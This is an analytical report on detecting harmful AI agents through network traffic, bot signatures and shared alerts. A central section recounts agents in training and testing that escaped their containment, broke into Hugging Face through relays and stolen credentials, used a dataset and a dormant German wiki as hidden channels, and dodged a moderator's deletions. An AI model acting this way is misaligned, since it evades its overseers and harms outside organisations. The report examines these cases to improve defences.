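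On another link, a lone opening packet in the sampled traffic was only 1.03 times as likely to come from a scanner as from a benign host, so it was almost no evidence of scanning. The detector still multiplied its score by 4 for each one. With the correct factor, it would have needed about 150 such packets in a row to reach the threshold of 99. Mai and colleagues got far fewer false alarms by also checking how many different addresses or ports a source contacted, which sampling distorts less.

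### The ANT dataset

These detectors predate AI agents. Li and colleagues built the ANT dataset in 2026 to test how much an organisation could infer from agents' own traffic. They recorded 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, using five combinations of a model and an agent program such as Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code. Seventeen tasks were ordinary, such as fixing bugs, checking scientific claims and booking trains. The three harmful tasks, which made up 416 of the runs, were writing attack code, trying to escape from a restricted Python environment, and attacking Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate security holes.

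Li and colleagues trained 13 existing traffic classifiers on these recordings and hid the IP addresses so that the classifiers couldn't memorise destinations. The test set contained 189 harmless and 20 harmful runs.

All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but a method that labeled every run harmless would be too. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the harmful runs. The table gives results for seven methods, with the published rates converted into numbers of runs.

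| Method | Accuracy | Harmful runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything harmless | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC, NetMamba (each) | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion, TrafficFormer (each) | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

The test set is too small to measure rare errors. A method that wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 189 runs, so the zeros in the table are compatible with any false positive rate up to about 1.6%. Catching 17 of 20 harmful runs is compatible with a true recall of about 62% to 97%. Li and colleagues also split the runs of each task at random between training and testing, so the classifiers were trained on all three kinds of attack, and the results don't measure how well they would catch a new kind.

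The averages matter less than which attacks each method caught. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the attacks on the Juice Shop website but none of the runs in which the agent wrote attack code or tried to escape its Python environment. Attacking a website changes the traffic because the agent scans the site and sends it hostile inputs, whereas writing attack code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code. Some other methods, including Tik-Tok and ARES, did fairly well on all three kinds of attack.

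This is mildly good news for network operators, because the Juice Shop attacks most resemble an attack on somebody else's system. Code that an agent has written but not used hasn't yet hurt anyone. However, no task in the dataset has the agent disguise its traffic or work slowly to avoid notice, as a competent attacker would.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the methods could tell what kind of work each agent was doing. With five kinds to choose from, the best method was right 72.7% of the time and the worst 43.1%. Across all the methods, 35.1% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were mislabelled as general question answering, which also involves searching, reading and writing an answer. When eight of the methods had to sort single steps within a run, such as a search or a file download, into 47 groups, accuracy fell to between 35.5% and 46.2%.

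Li and colleagues retrained eight methods on only the calls to the model, and these identified the kind of work 5.6 percentage points more accurately on average than with all the traffic. Without the calls, accuracy fell by 4.3 points. A self-hosted agent's model calls may never cross the network, so an operator might have to rely on the less informative traffic that remains.

### Why most alarms would be false

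In the table, Deep Fingerprinting has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. Of the 19 runs it flagged, 17 were harmful, a precision of 89%. Almost a tenth of the runs in the test were harmful. The share on a real network would presumably be much smaller, which would lower the precision.

Suppose an operator carries the traffic of a million agent runs a day and 100 of them are harmful. Both numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy:

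- Harmful runs caught: 0.85 × 100 = 85
- False alarms: 0.011 × 999,900 ≈ 11,000
- Precision: 85 / (85 + 11,000) ≈ 0.8%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would point to a harmful agent. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, checking one day's alarms would take more than 900 hours. If the operator instead cut off every flagged agent automatically, it would disconnect about 130 harmless agents for each harmful one.

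For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000, roughly 130 times lower than in the ANT test. To be reasonably confident that a detector meets this rate, researchers would need to test it on about 35,000 harmless runs and get no false alarms.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful runs are. If one run in 100 were harmful, rather than one in 10,000, about 44% of the runs flagged by the same detector would be harmful. The detector could then be useful for examining a group of agents already under suspicion, even though it would be far too imprecise for screening all agents.

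### Second checks and repeated alarms

An operator could screen all traffic with a detector that needs little computation, then check whatever it flags with a more careful one before acting. If the second detector had the same error rates as Deep Fingerprinting and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag about 72 of the 85 harmful runs, along with 121 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 0.8% to 37%.

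The two detectors' errors are probably not independent, though. A hired tester's agent that looks like an attacker to one traffic detector will probably look like one to another. If the second detector wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, about 5,500 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 1.3%. A second check helps much more if it uses different evidence, such as a complaint from the target, the model provider's record of the conversation or an alert shared by another company. Any second check can only remove alarms, so it can't recover the 15 harmful runs that the first detector missed.

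Waiting for repeated alarms works in much the same way. One alarm from Deep Fingerprinting multiplies the odds that an agent is harmful by 0.85/0.011, or about 77. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, the probability that the agent is harmful is 0.8% after one alarm, 37% after two and 98% after three. The threshold random walk relies on the same reasoning, and this approach would solve most of the problem if errors were independent.

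Harmless agents often repeat the same actions. A company's nightly security test might set off the same false alarm each time, and after three nights the operator would be almost certain that the test was harmful. The operator also needs to know that the alarms concern the same agent, which is difficult if customers share an address or the agent moves between rented computers. And an attack may be over before the third alarm.

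### Detecting from the agent's own machine

Changing where the detector runs might help more than improving its statistics. Two studies from 2026 put it on the same machine as the agent, which gives it access to information that a network operator lacks. *ShieldNet*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, looks for tools that secretly do harm while an agent uses them. Canale and Soulis look for agents that an employer hasn't approved.

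| | ShieldNet (Yuan and colleagues) | Agent Detector (Canale and Soulis) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Packets and decrypted web traffic | Running programs, connections, settings and installed software |
| Test | 19,961 combinations of tool and attack, including 996 harmless cases | 12 imitation agents and 9 ordinary workloads, five rounds |
| Main result | Caught over 99% of harmful tools | Caught all 12 agents in most rounds |
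| False alarms | 2.2% of harmless tools | None of the 9 workloads |
| Outside its reach | Tools running on remote servers; harm that causes no traffic | Agents inside a virtual machine; agents using an unknown relay |

ShieldNet deals with third-party tools that an agent loads through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Yuan and colleagues hid attacks inside such tools without changing the tools' descriptions or answers. In one example, an agent asked a tool for the time in India. The tool answered correctly but also copied the settings of a device on the local network. Neither the model nor the user could detect the attack from the answer.

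To catch this, ShieldNet routes the machine's web traffic through a local program that can decrypt it because the machine is set to trust the program's certificate. ShieldNet also blocks QUIC so applications can't bypass the decryption. It then turns the traffic into a list of events, such as name lookups and web requests, and a small language model labels the list as harmless or as a type of attack.

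When Yuan and colleagues removed the decrypted records, ShieldNet's false positive rate rose from about 2% to 89.7%, because an agent's normal encrypted calls looked like stolen data leaving the machine. Li and colleagues got much lower rates from encrypted traffic, but their problem was easier because each run was harmful or harmless as a whole, while Yuan and colleagues hid short attacks inside legitimate jobs. About 96% of ShieldNet's training examples were malicious, which may also have biased it toward classifying traffic as malicious when the evidence was thin.

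Knowing what is normal on a network also mattered. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, both far larger than ShieldNet's model, wrongly flagged 28.4% and 26.5% of harmless tools when given the same traffic. They often mistook routine messages between neighbouring machines for an attacker exploring the network. ShieldNet had learned to treat those messages as normal, but it might need retraining on a network where normal traffic differs.

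There is also a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested a live version that examined the latest 100 events every time 50 new ones arrived. On average, it raised the alarm 5.8 seconds after an attack had finished, with a false positive rate of 2.9%. Examining 30 events at a time cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised the false positive rate to 16.5%, because more checks create more chances for a false alarm. Even the faster version usually can't stop a short attack before it ends.

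ShieldNet also has the base-rate problem. Its false positive rate for a single use of a tool was 0.8%, so a million harmless uses would produce about 8,000 false alarms. But a company whose agents use tools 1,000 times a day would get only about eight a day, and its staff could check each one. They could also list the outside services each tool should contact, which Yuan and colleagues suggest as a way to remove many of the remaining errors.

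Agent Detector relies on identifying the service a program contacts. Canale and Soulis compared it with two rules that used only behaviour, such as whether a program held an encrypted connection and also ran commands. Both rules flagged an ordinary software installation and all three test programs that behaved like agents but didn't contact a language model. Agent Detector flagged none of these because it identified which connections led to a language model.

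The detector raised no false alarms in nine workloads, but a test that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 28%. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after an earlier version wrongly flagged one of the nine. Detection also depends on timing. In a separate experiment, the detector noticed an intermittently connected agent in 15 of 40 scans, and it missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan.

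Most network operators can't use either method. An access provider has no trusted certificate on its customers' machines and can't list the programs running there. A CDN sees decrypted requests, but only those to the websites it protects.

Agent Detector also checks whether an agent is approved, which is easier than determining whether it is harmful. It would flag an unapproved agent that was only editing a spreadsheet, and it would still classify an approved agent as approved while that agent attacked another company. An employer can at least list the agents it allows, but an access provider has no such list for the homes and offices it connects.

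## What networks showed when agents misbehaved in 2026

In 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing got past the controls meant to contain them and acted on other people's systems. In the two best-documented incidents, agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki as a message board in May and June, and broke into Hugging Face in July. The evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents were involved, and from the victims and outside researchers. None comes from the companies that carried the traffic, so we can only infer what those companies could have seen.

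### Alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. It took more than three weeks to get from the first network alert to an explanation:

| Date (2026) | Event | Signal |
|---|---|---|
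| 27 June | OpenAI investigates a port sweep and lets the test continue | Scanning inside OpenAI's network |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | Server outage |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | None that OpenAI reports |
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out some 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovers | Several at Hugging Face, which nobody connected in time |
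| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents did it | AI-assisted review of security data |
| 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests | Unusual account activity |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident | Matching credentials, hostname and storage account |

OpenAI's monitoring tool detected the port sweep, which was a clear signal. OpenAI reports that responders traced the sweep to the security test. The responders also found that agents were using an internal server, meant for software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

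The detector worked, but the decision that followed was a mistake. An agent in a security test is supposed to probe things, so a sweep is easy to explain away. OpenAI's responders knew the test was authorised, which an outside operator would not have known, and this probably made the alert look harmless.

The second alert came late on 4 July, when the load from the agents' activity made the package server unavailable. Responders discovered the takeover, took the server offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. But an internal team had already noticed agents' messages and their forbidden internet access around 26 May.

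### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of fewer than three a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT firm, counts 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, or about five a minute. One action may open several connections or none, so these aren't counts of flows. But a large website handles far more requests than this, so a transit carrier would have had no reason to notice the volume.

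The agents spent the first two days mostly preparing. According to OpenAI, they first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts security alerts. The system flagged the break-in when it connected several signals, none of which was enough on its own to reveal the agents. But according to noze, different layers of monitoring had raised alerts during the attack, and nobody gave them a high enough priority to piece them together while it was happening. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed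 its response.

The attack also looked smaller from the outside than it was. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Two of them work for METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

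If those 700 agents produced all the recovered actions, each made only about 25 on average. A detector that required repeated alarms about the same agent would have had little data on each one. Separating the agents by IP address probably wouldn't have worked, because many sent their traffic through the same few relays. Their coordination messages went through OpenAI's own server, where no outside carrier could observe them.

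### Commands over ordinary websites

Defenders often find a break-in by looking for its command channel, since a company's machines rarely have a good reason to contact an unknown server. The agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face instead of setting up their own server. OpenAI reports that a script on the compromised machines fetched new commands from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the victim's timeline, which gives much the same account. The agents read the results on a computer outside Hugging Face that had no direct connection to the compromised machines.

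They used other public services too, including sites for sharing text and files. noze points out that such sites have excellent reputations, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains wouldn't flag them.

A connection every five seconds resembles the regular check-ins that operators look for. Hugging Face's cloud host could perhaps have found this pattern in its flow records. However, the compromised machines were meant to process datasets from Hugging Face, so connections to it were normal. If the script kept one connection open, the records might also show a single long flow instead of thousands of short ones.

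Even Hugging Face had trouble reading its own logs afterwards. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, because the agents had scrambled their data. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack code in the logs, just as they would for an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run itself. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what usually takes days.

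Flow records did rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. Byte totals are poor evidence of what someone took, but they can put an upper limit on how much.

### What outside operators could have seen

An access provider would probably have seen none of the break-in, because the agents and their targets were in data centres, not homes. Any traffic that crossed a transit carrier's network would have looked like encrypted visits to popular websites.

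Cloud hosts had a better chance of noticing the attack. The agents launched much of it from a computer belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud host. The customer's program was meant to run a security benchmark. By OpenAI's account, the agents used it to contact outside services, pass requests through short-lived tunnels and publish results on public sites. Later they used it to join Hugging Face's private network. Modal could in principle have noticed that the customer's outgoing connections had changed. But Modal's business is running other people's code, and many of its customers presumably contact new services every day.

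An alert at Modal would also have led to the wrong party. The account belonged to a customer whose only mistake was leaving an application open to the public, while the agents' model ran at OpenAI. Cutting off the computer might have delayed the attack, and Modal could have done that, but the agents already had other relays.

Records of account activity probably offered stronger evidence than network traffic. The agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's cloud systems, and a cloud host that logs how customers use their accounts might have noticed a change in that use. This is roughly how OpenAI caught the agents in its own systems on 19 July. DNS logs would have been less useful, at least for part of the attack, because the agents used encrypted DNS to look up Hugging Face's database servers.

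### How the two companies found the link

The day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity around the package server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems six days earlier, but that protected only Hugging Face. Agents kept running at OpenAI and were now attacking OpenAI itself.

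On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. These details confirmed the link to OpenAI within a day, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet.

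Each company had half of the evidence, and comparing a few exact identifiers was enough, so neither needed traffic fingerprinting. Exchanging the identifiers earlier might have shortened the delay considerably, which is the main argument for the proposals on sharing alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its own warnings long before Hugging Face had anything to share, which makes the delay look worse.

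OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for, but it's plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which no network operator could read.

### The German wiki

The other incident began earlier but did not become public until September. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German site about programming that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents had to answer a series of questions by searching the web within strict time limits. They were supposed to read websites without writing to them, but they used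 the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits on the wiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service OpenAI often uses.

A human moderator was the first person to notice. According to Willison's timeline, agents started posting lists of links on 24 May, and the moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made around 13,000 edits in a week. Deleting pages didn't stop the agents. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

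The wiki's first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on 21 June. The edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had discovered the message board and stepped in. The timing fits, and visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses on 26 June suggest that staff were investigating. But this doesn't prove that the first visit led to the stop, because a run of tests could also have ended on schedule.

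OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the activity wasn't related to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The company said it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and had disclosed relevant incidents. OpenAI also objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the wiki matters to any account of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI knew about the wiki when it made its later decisions. Mowshowitz wants the law to require such disclosures. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, has asked whether the case proves the need for mandatory rules.

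### What Microsoft and the wiki could have seen

The traffic that overwhelmed the wiki was negligible for Microsoft. The agents made 13,000 edits in a week, or about 77 an hour. The wiki received hundreds of times more edits that week than people had made in ten years. For Microsoft, this was very little traffic from a major customer, whose agents were probably visiting thousands of other sites as well.

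Microsoft could presumably have linked the traffic to an account. But if the connections used HTTPS, it couldn't have told whether an agent was reading pages, which the rules allowed, or writing them, which broke the rules. A detector could have looked for customers who suddenly started contacting one obscure site repeatedly, but it would also have flagged many web crawlers, archives and ordinary research agents.

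A transit carrier on the route would have seen the same traffic but known less about the customer. An access provider would have seen none of the agents' traffic unless it connected the wiki's server.

The wiki's owner had by far the best evidence, because the wiki's edit history contained the text of most posts and its logs contained the addresses they came from. Even a crude limit on edits per day would have triggered an alert, and blocking Azure's addresses would have stopped nearly all the edits while affecting few human users, since few remained. The block might not have worked for long, because the agents also used addresses from Tor, Amazon's cloud and DigitalOcean. A large website could not block Azure as readily, because many legitimate services run there.

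Reading the pages also solved the problem of attribution, because the agents called themselves OpenAI agents. No carrier could get that clue from packet sizes. The wiki lacked someone who had time to look and knew whom to tell.

### Incidents found later

Reuters reports that the researchers found the wiki's message board in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. That was three months after the first posts and two months after nearly all activity had ended. Once their report was out, others could search for the same traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites, the first within hours.

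Another Reuters article explains how they did it. Many searched for identical text or similar usernames on other sites, or for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. In some cases, they traced addresses to Azure. Their totals differed, but all those who spoke to Reuters had found more than ten sites. Reuters couldn't verify every site. An Azure address alone is weak evidence because many other customers use the service, but it is much stronger when combined with an unusual question and a matching username.

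These searches can find only agents that write in public and leave distinctive text, so the known incidents are a biased sample. They provide little evidence about how often agents misbehave without leaving such traces, or about self-hosted agents whose owners would never publish an investigation.

CPO Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national health portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. If so, the government got no warning for about three months from its own monitoring, its network operators or OpenAI. The magazine also mentions a long campaign by agents against the statistics website of UN Trade and Development.

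Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

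## Signed identities, decoys and shared alerts

The agents on the German wiki happened to name the company behind them. Several projects aim to make such evidence routinely available. Agents would sign their requests so that websites could check who runs them, decoy systems would attract agents that hide, and companies would share their alerts. Some large companies already use signing. Decoys for agents are being tested, and the main plan for an alert exchange is still only a proposal.

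### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites have traditionally recognised bots by their IP addresses and by the user agent string, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Any program can copy that text, and cloud hosts move addresses from one customer to another. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a digital signature to each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

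The scheme relies on pairs of keys. A private key creates signatures and stays secret, while anyone can use the matching public key to check them. Suppose the agent that looked up the price of a spare part comes from a company that takes part:

1. **Publishing the key.** The company puts its public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. **Signing.** Before the agent contacts the shop, the software around the model uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the shop's domain name, the company's domain name, the current time and an expiry time.
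3. **Sending.** The request carries the signature, a list of what it covers and the location of the public key.
4. **Checking.** The shop, or the CDN in front of it, downloads the public key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
5. **Applying a policy.** The signature turns out to be valid, invalid or impossible to check, for example because the key file is offline. The shop can then let the agent in, limit its requests, charge it or block it.

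The shop and the company don't need any earlier contact. But the signature normally travels inside the encrypted connection, so access providers and transit carriers can't read it. Among network operators, only the CDN benefits much from it.

A minimal signature covers the shop's domain name but not the page address or the content of the request, though the company can choose to sign those too. Anyone who gets hold of a request with a minimal signature can reuse that signature on different requests to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

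A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the draft includes no way to revoke one. The company can delete the matching public key from its file, but a site that refreshes its copy once a day could accept the thief's requests until the next refresh.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controls a particular web address vouches for the key. This helps when the agent comes from a company that wants to behave well. If OpenAI's web tools had signed their requests to the German wiki, and the wiki had recorded the signatures, the moderator would have had proof of who was responsible in May.

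A signature doesn't prove that an agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing, as Meunier and Major point out. An attacker can buy a domain, publish a key and correctly sign every request in an attack. If a site blocks that domain, the attacker can buy another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a signature doesn't even prove that the sender is an agent, since a simple script can use the same identity.

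An agent that wants to hide can leave its requests unsigned. Most web requests have no signature, so Meunier and Major conclude that a missing one reveals nothing about the sender. They write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". *FP-Agent* (2026) calls voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against browsing agents that don't identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of the 30 agents it examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six used browser-like user agent strings and home or local IP addresses, which made them look like people.

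A site could demand signatures from all bots, but it would still have to work out which unsigned visitors are bots. Cloudflare's tool for this, Precursor, analyses cursor movements and other behaviour throughout a visit. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report 206 million Precursor checks in 24 hours across 73,438 sites. Cursor movements are probably better evidence than packet sizes, but the site is still guessing and will sometimes be wrong.

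Much of an attack may also be impossible to sign, because Web Bot Auth works only with HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. It doesn't cover port scans or most remote logins. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has formed a working group on the subject, but the charter in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* excludes interfaces meant only for programs, bots' reputations and ways to spot bots that don't take part. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked through relays and stolen credentials, so they would probably have left no OpenAI signature.

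Cloudflare also judges bots by their behaviour. According to its *Verified bots*, a bot can get verified status only if it identifies itself honestly and does not abuse its access. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces ongoing checks of whether these bots obey robots.txt, a file in which a site lists where bots may go, and whether they respect a site's "too many requests" replies. Bots that abuse the status can lose it. These checks should catch crawlers that ignore a site's limits, but they would do little about an agent that follows the rules for months and then logs in with a stolen password.

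### Progress towards a standard

Companies started using Web Bot Auth well before the IETF had adopted a draft. Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme in July 2025. The IETF approved the working group's charter that October, with a plan to finish the main specifications by April 2026. The group missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September 2026. The draft may still change.

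Some of the delay came from disagreement about the purpose. Minutes published by the IETF (2025) show that several participants at a November 2025 meeting asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions. One of them, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone could publish someone else's public key on their own domain. The current draft partly addresses this risk by requiring sites to look up an agent by its key and web address together.

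The AI Agent Index found only one agent among its 30 that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Others have since joined, at least in part:

| Company | Use of Web Bot Auth by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent signs its requests |
| Amazon | Its agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, signs browser traffic |
| Google | Signs some requests from some agents, as an experiment |
| Cloudflare | Checks signatures across its network |
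| Visa, Mastercard | Built payment schemes for shopping agents on the same foundation |

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and DNS records as well as signatures. Web Bot Auth has an impressive list of supporters, but the list doesn't show how much agent traffic is signed, and the companies on it are the least likely to hide their identities.

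Amazon's service signs with a single key of its own, although Rijo reports that it plans separate keys for customers. If one customer's agent misbehaved, a site that relied on the signature would have to block all of the service's agents or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem that a website sees the intermediary and not the person behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a possible fix, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking the wider question of agent identity to the IETF.

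Identifying individual accounts would make blocking far more precise, but it could also help sites track people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, and asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for.

### The dispute over open access

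In *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, Romm and Hufnagel set out Cloudflare's case that every AI bot should eventually prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. Without signatures, impostors can copy the name of a bot that a site allows and then ignore the site's rules. When Romm and Hufnagel wrote, Anthropic published only a user agent string, so sites couldn't confirm which requests were really Anthropic's, and xAI's bot didn't identify itself at all. Signing would also keep sites from blaming honest bot operators for what impostors do.

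The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that AI bots can overload websites and supports efforts to address this. But it objects that cryptographic identity also makes it easy to block everyone else. A site could admit only a preapproved list of bots and charge for a place on it, or use the list to keep out competitors and dissidents. Researchers, archivists and startups that couldn't pay would lose access to public pages. A presentation to the IETF group, *mission critical web data the bot auth threat*, gives examples of work that might suffer, including the scraping that supported Britain's response to COVID and charities' monitoring of hate speech.

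This worry is more plausible because Cloudflare both sells tools for charging bots and decides which bots are verified. It added signatures to its verified bots programme on the same day that it began testing charges for crawlers. Rijo doubts that this was a coincidence, since a site has to know which crawler to bill. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) says that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is now automated, and offers site owners tools to charge for access. Cloudflare requires bot operators to register their keys before it counts their traffic as verified.

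There are two good replies. First, the protocol itself has no gatekeeper, because anyone with a domain can publish a key and start signing without permission. Meunier and Major also say that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Second, sites already shut agents out. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites mostly deny agents access, with a few intermediaries enforcing this for many sites. An operator that wants an exception can currently prove its identity with its own range of IP addresses, which is expensive for a small operator. A signature would prove it for little more than the price of a domain.

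These replies mostly answer the objection to the protocol, but the EFF is also worried about how sites will use it. A small archive could prove its identity and still be turned away by a site that admits only paying companies. The harm will depend on how many sites switch from blocking known offenders to admitting only approved visitors. Cloudflare's default settings will probably influence that more than the text of the standard will.

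A rival design, IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), warns that identifying each bot could harm the open web and proposes an anonymous alternative. It comes from Eric Rescorla, who also worked on Encrypted Client Hello. The agenda for a July meeting gave the two drafts 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also warns about gatekeepers. Its *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues against making users prove that their devices and software are "trusted". Anonymity would protect researchers and archivists, but it would remove what would have helped the wiki's moderator most, a reliable way to find out whose agents were responsible.

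### The detection-in-depth plan

Signing does not cover the agents that most need detecting. In their May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe two problems with such agents, besides attacks that spread their steps across several companies' systems. The first is that agents can change their methods as they go. The machines in a botnet all run the same program, so defenders can use one known pattern to stop them all. The second is that agents could attack many targets in different industries and countries at once, while defenders mostly share information within a single industry or country.

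Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect no single method to be enough, so they propose several layers, which they call detection-in-depth. They also argue that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chances. Some simple arithmetic makes this plausible. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete simulated break-ins of 32 steps on small, weakly defended networks. If a defender has the same chance p of noticing each step, and the chances are independent, then:

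P(nobody notices) = (1 − p)³²

| Chance of noticing each step | Chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

Real steps are not independent, because an agent that gets past a monitoring tool once will often get past it again. Someone also has to act on an alert in time, which both OpenAI and Hugging Face failed to do in July despite having early alerts.

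The report proposes five mechanisms, which are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers for critical infrastructure | Show which agents contact power grids, water systems and similar services | Proposal; no agreed standard |
| AI analysis of alerts | Sort and connect alerts faster than people can | In use, including at Hugging Face |
| Agent honeypots | Attract attacking agents to decoys and record their methods | Research trials |
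| Agent security alert standard | Make companies' warnings consistent and quick to use | Proposal |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) | Combine evidence from many companies | Proposal |

An agent identifier would be a lasting, cryptographically verifiable credential attached to an agent's traffic. It resembles a Web Bot Auth signature, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or reward the use of agent identifiers by companies that run critical infrastructure. They also want governments and industry to agree on compatible standards soon, before large companies lock customers into their own.

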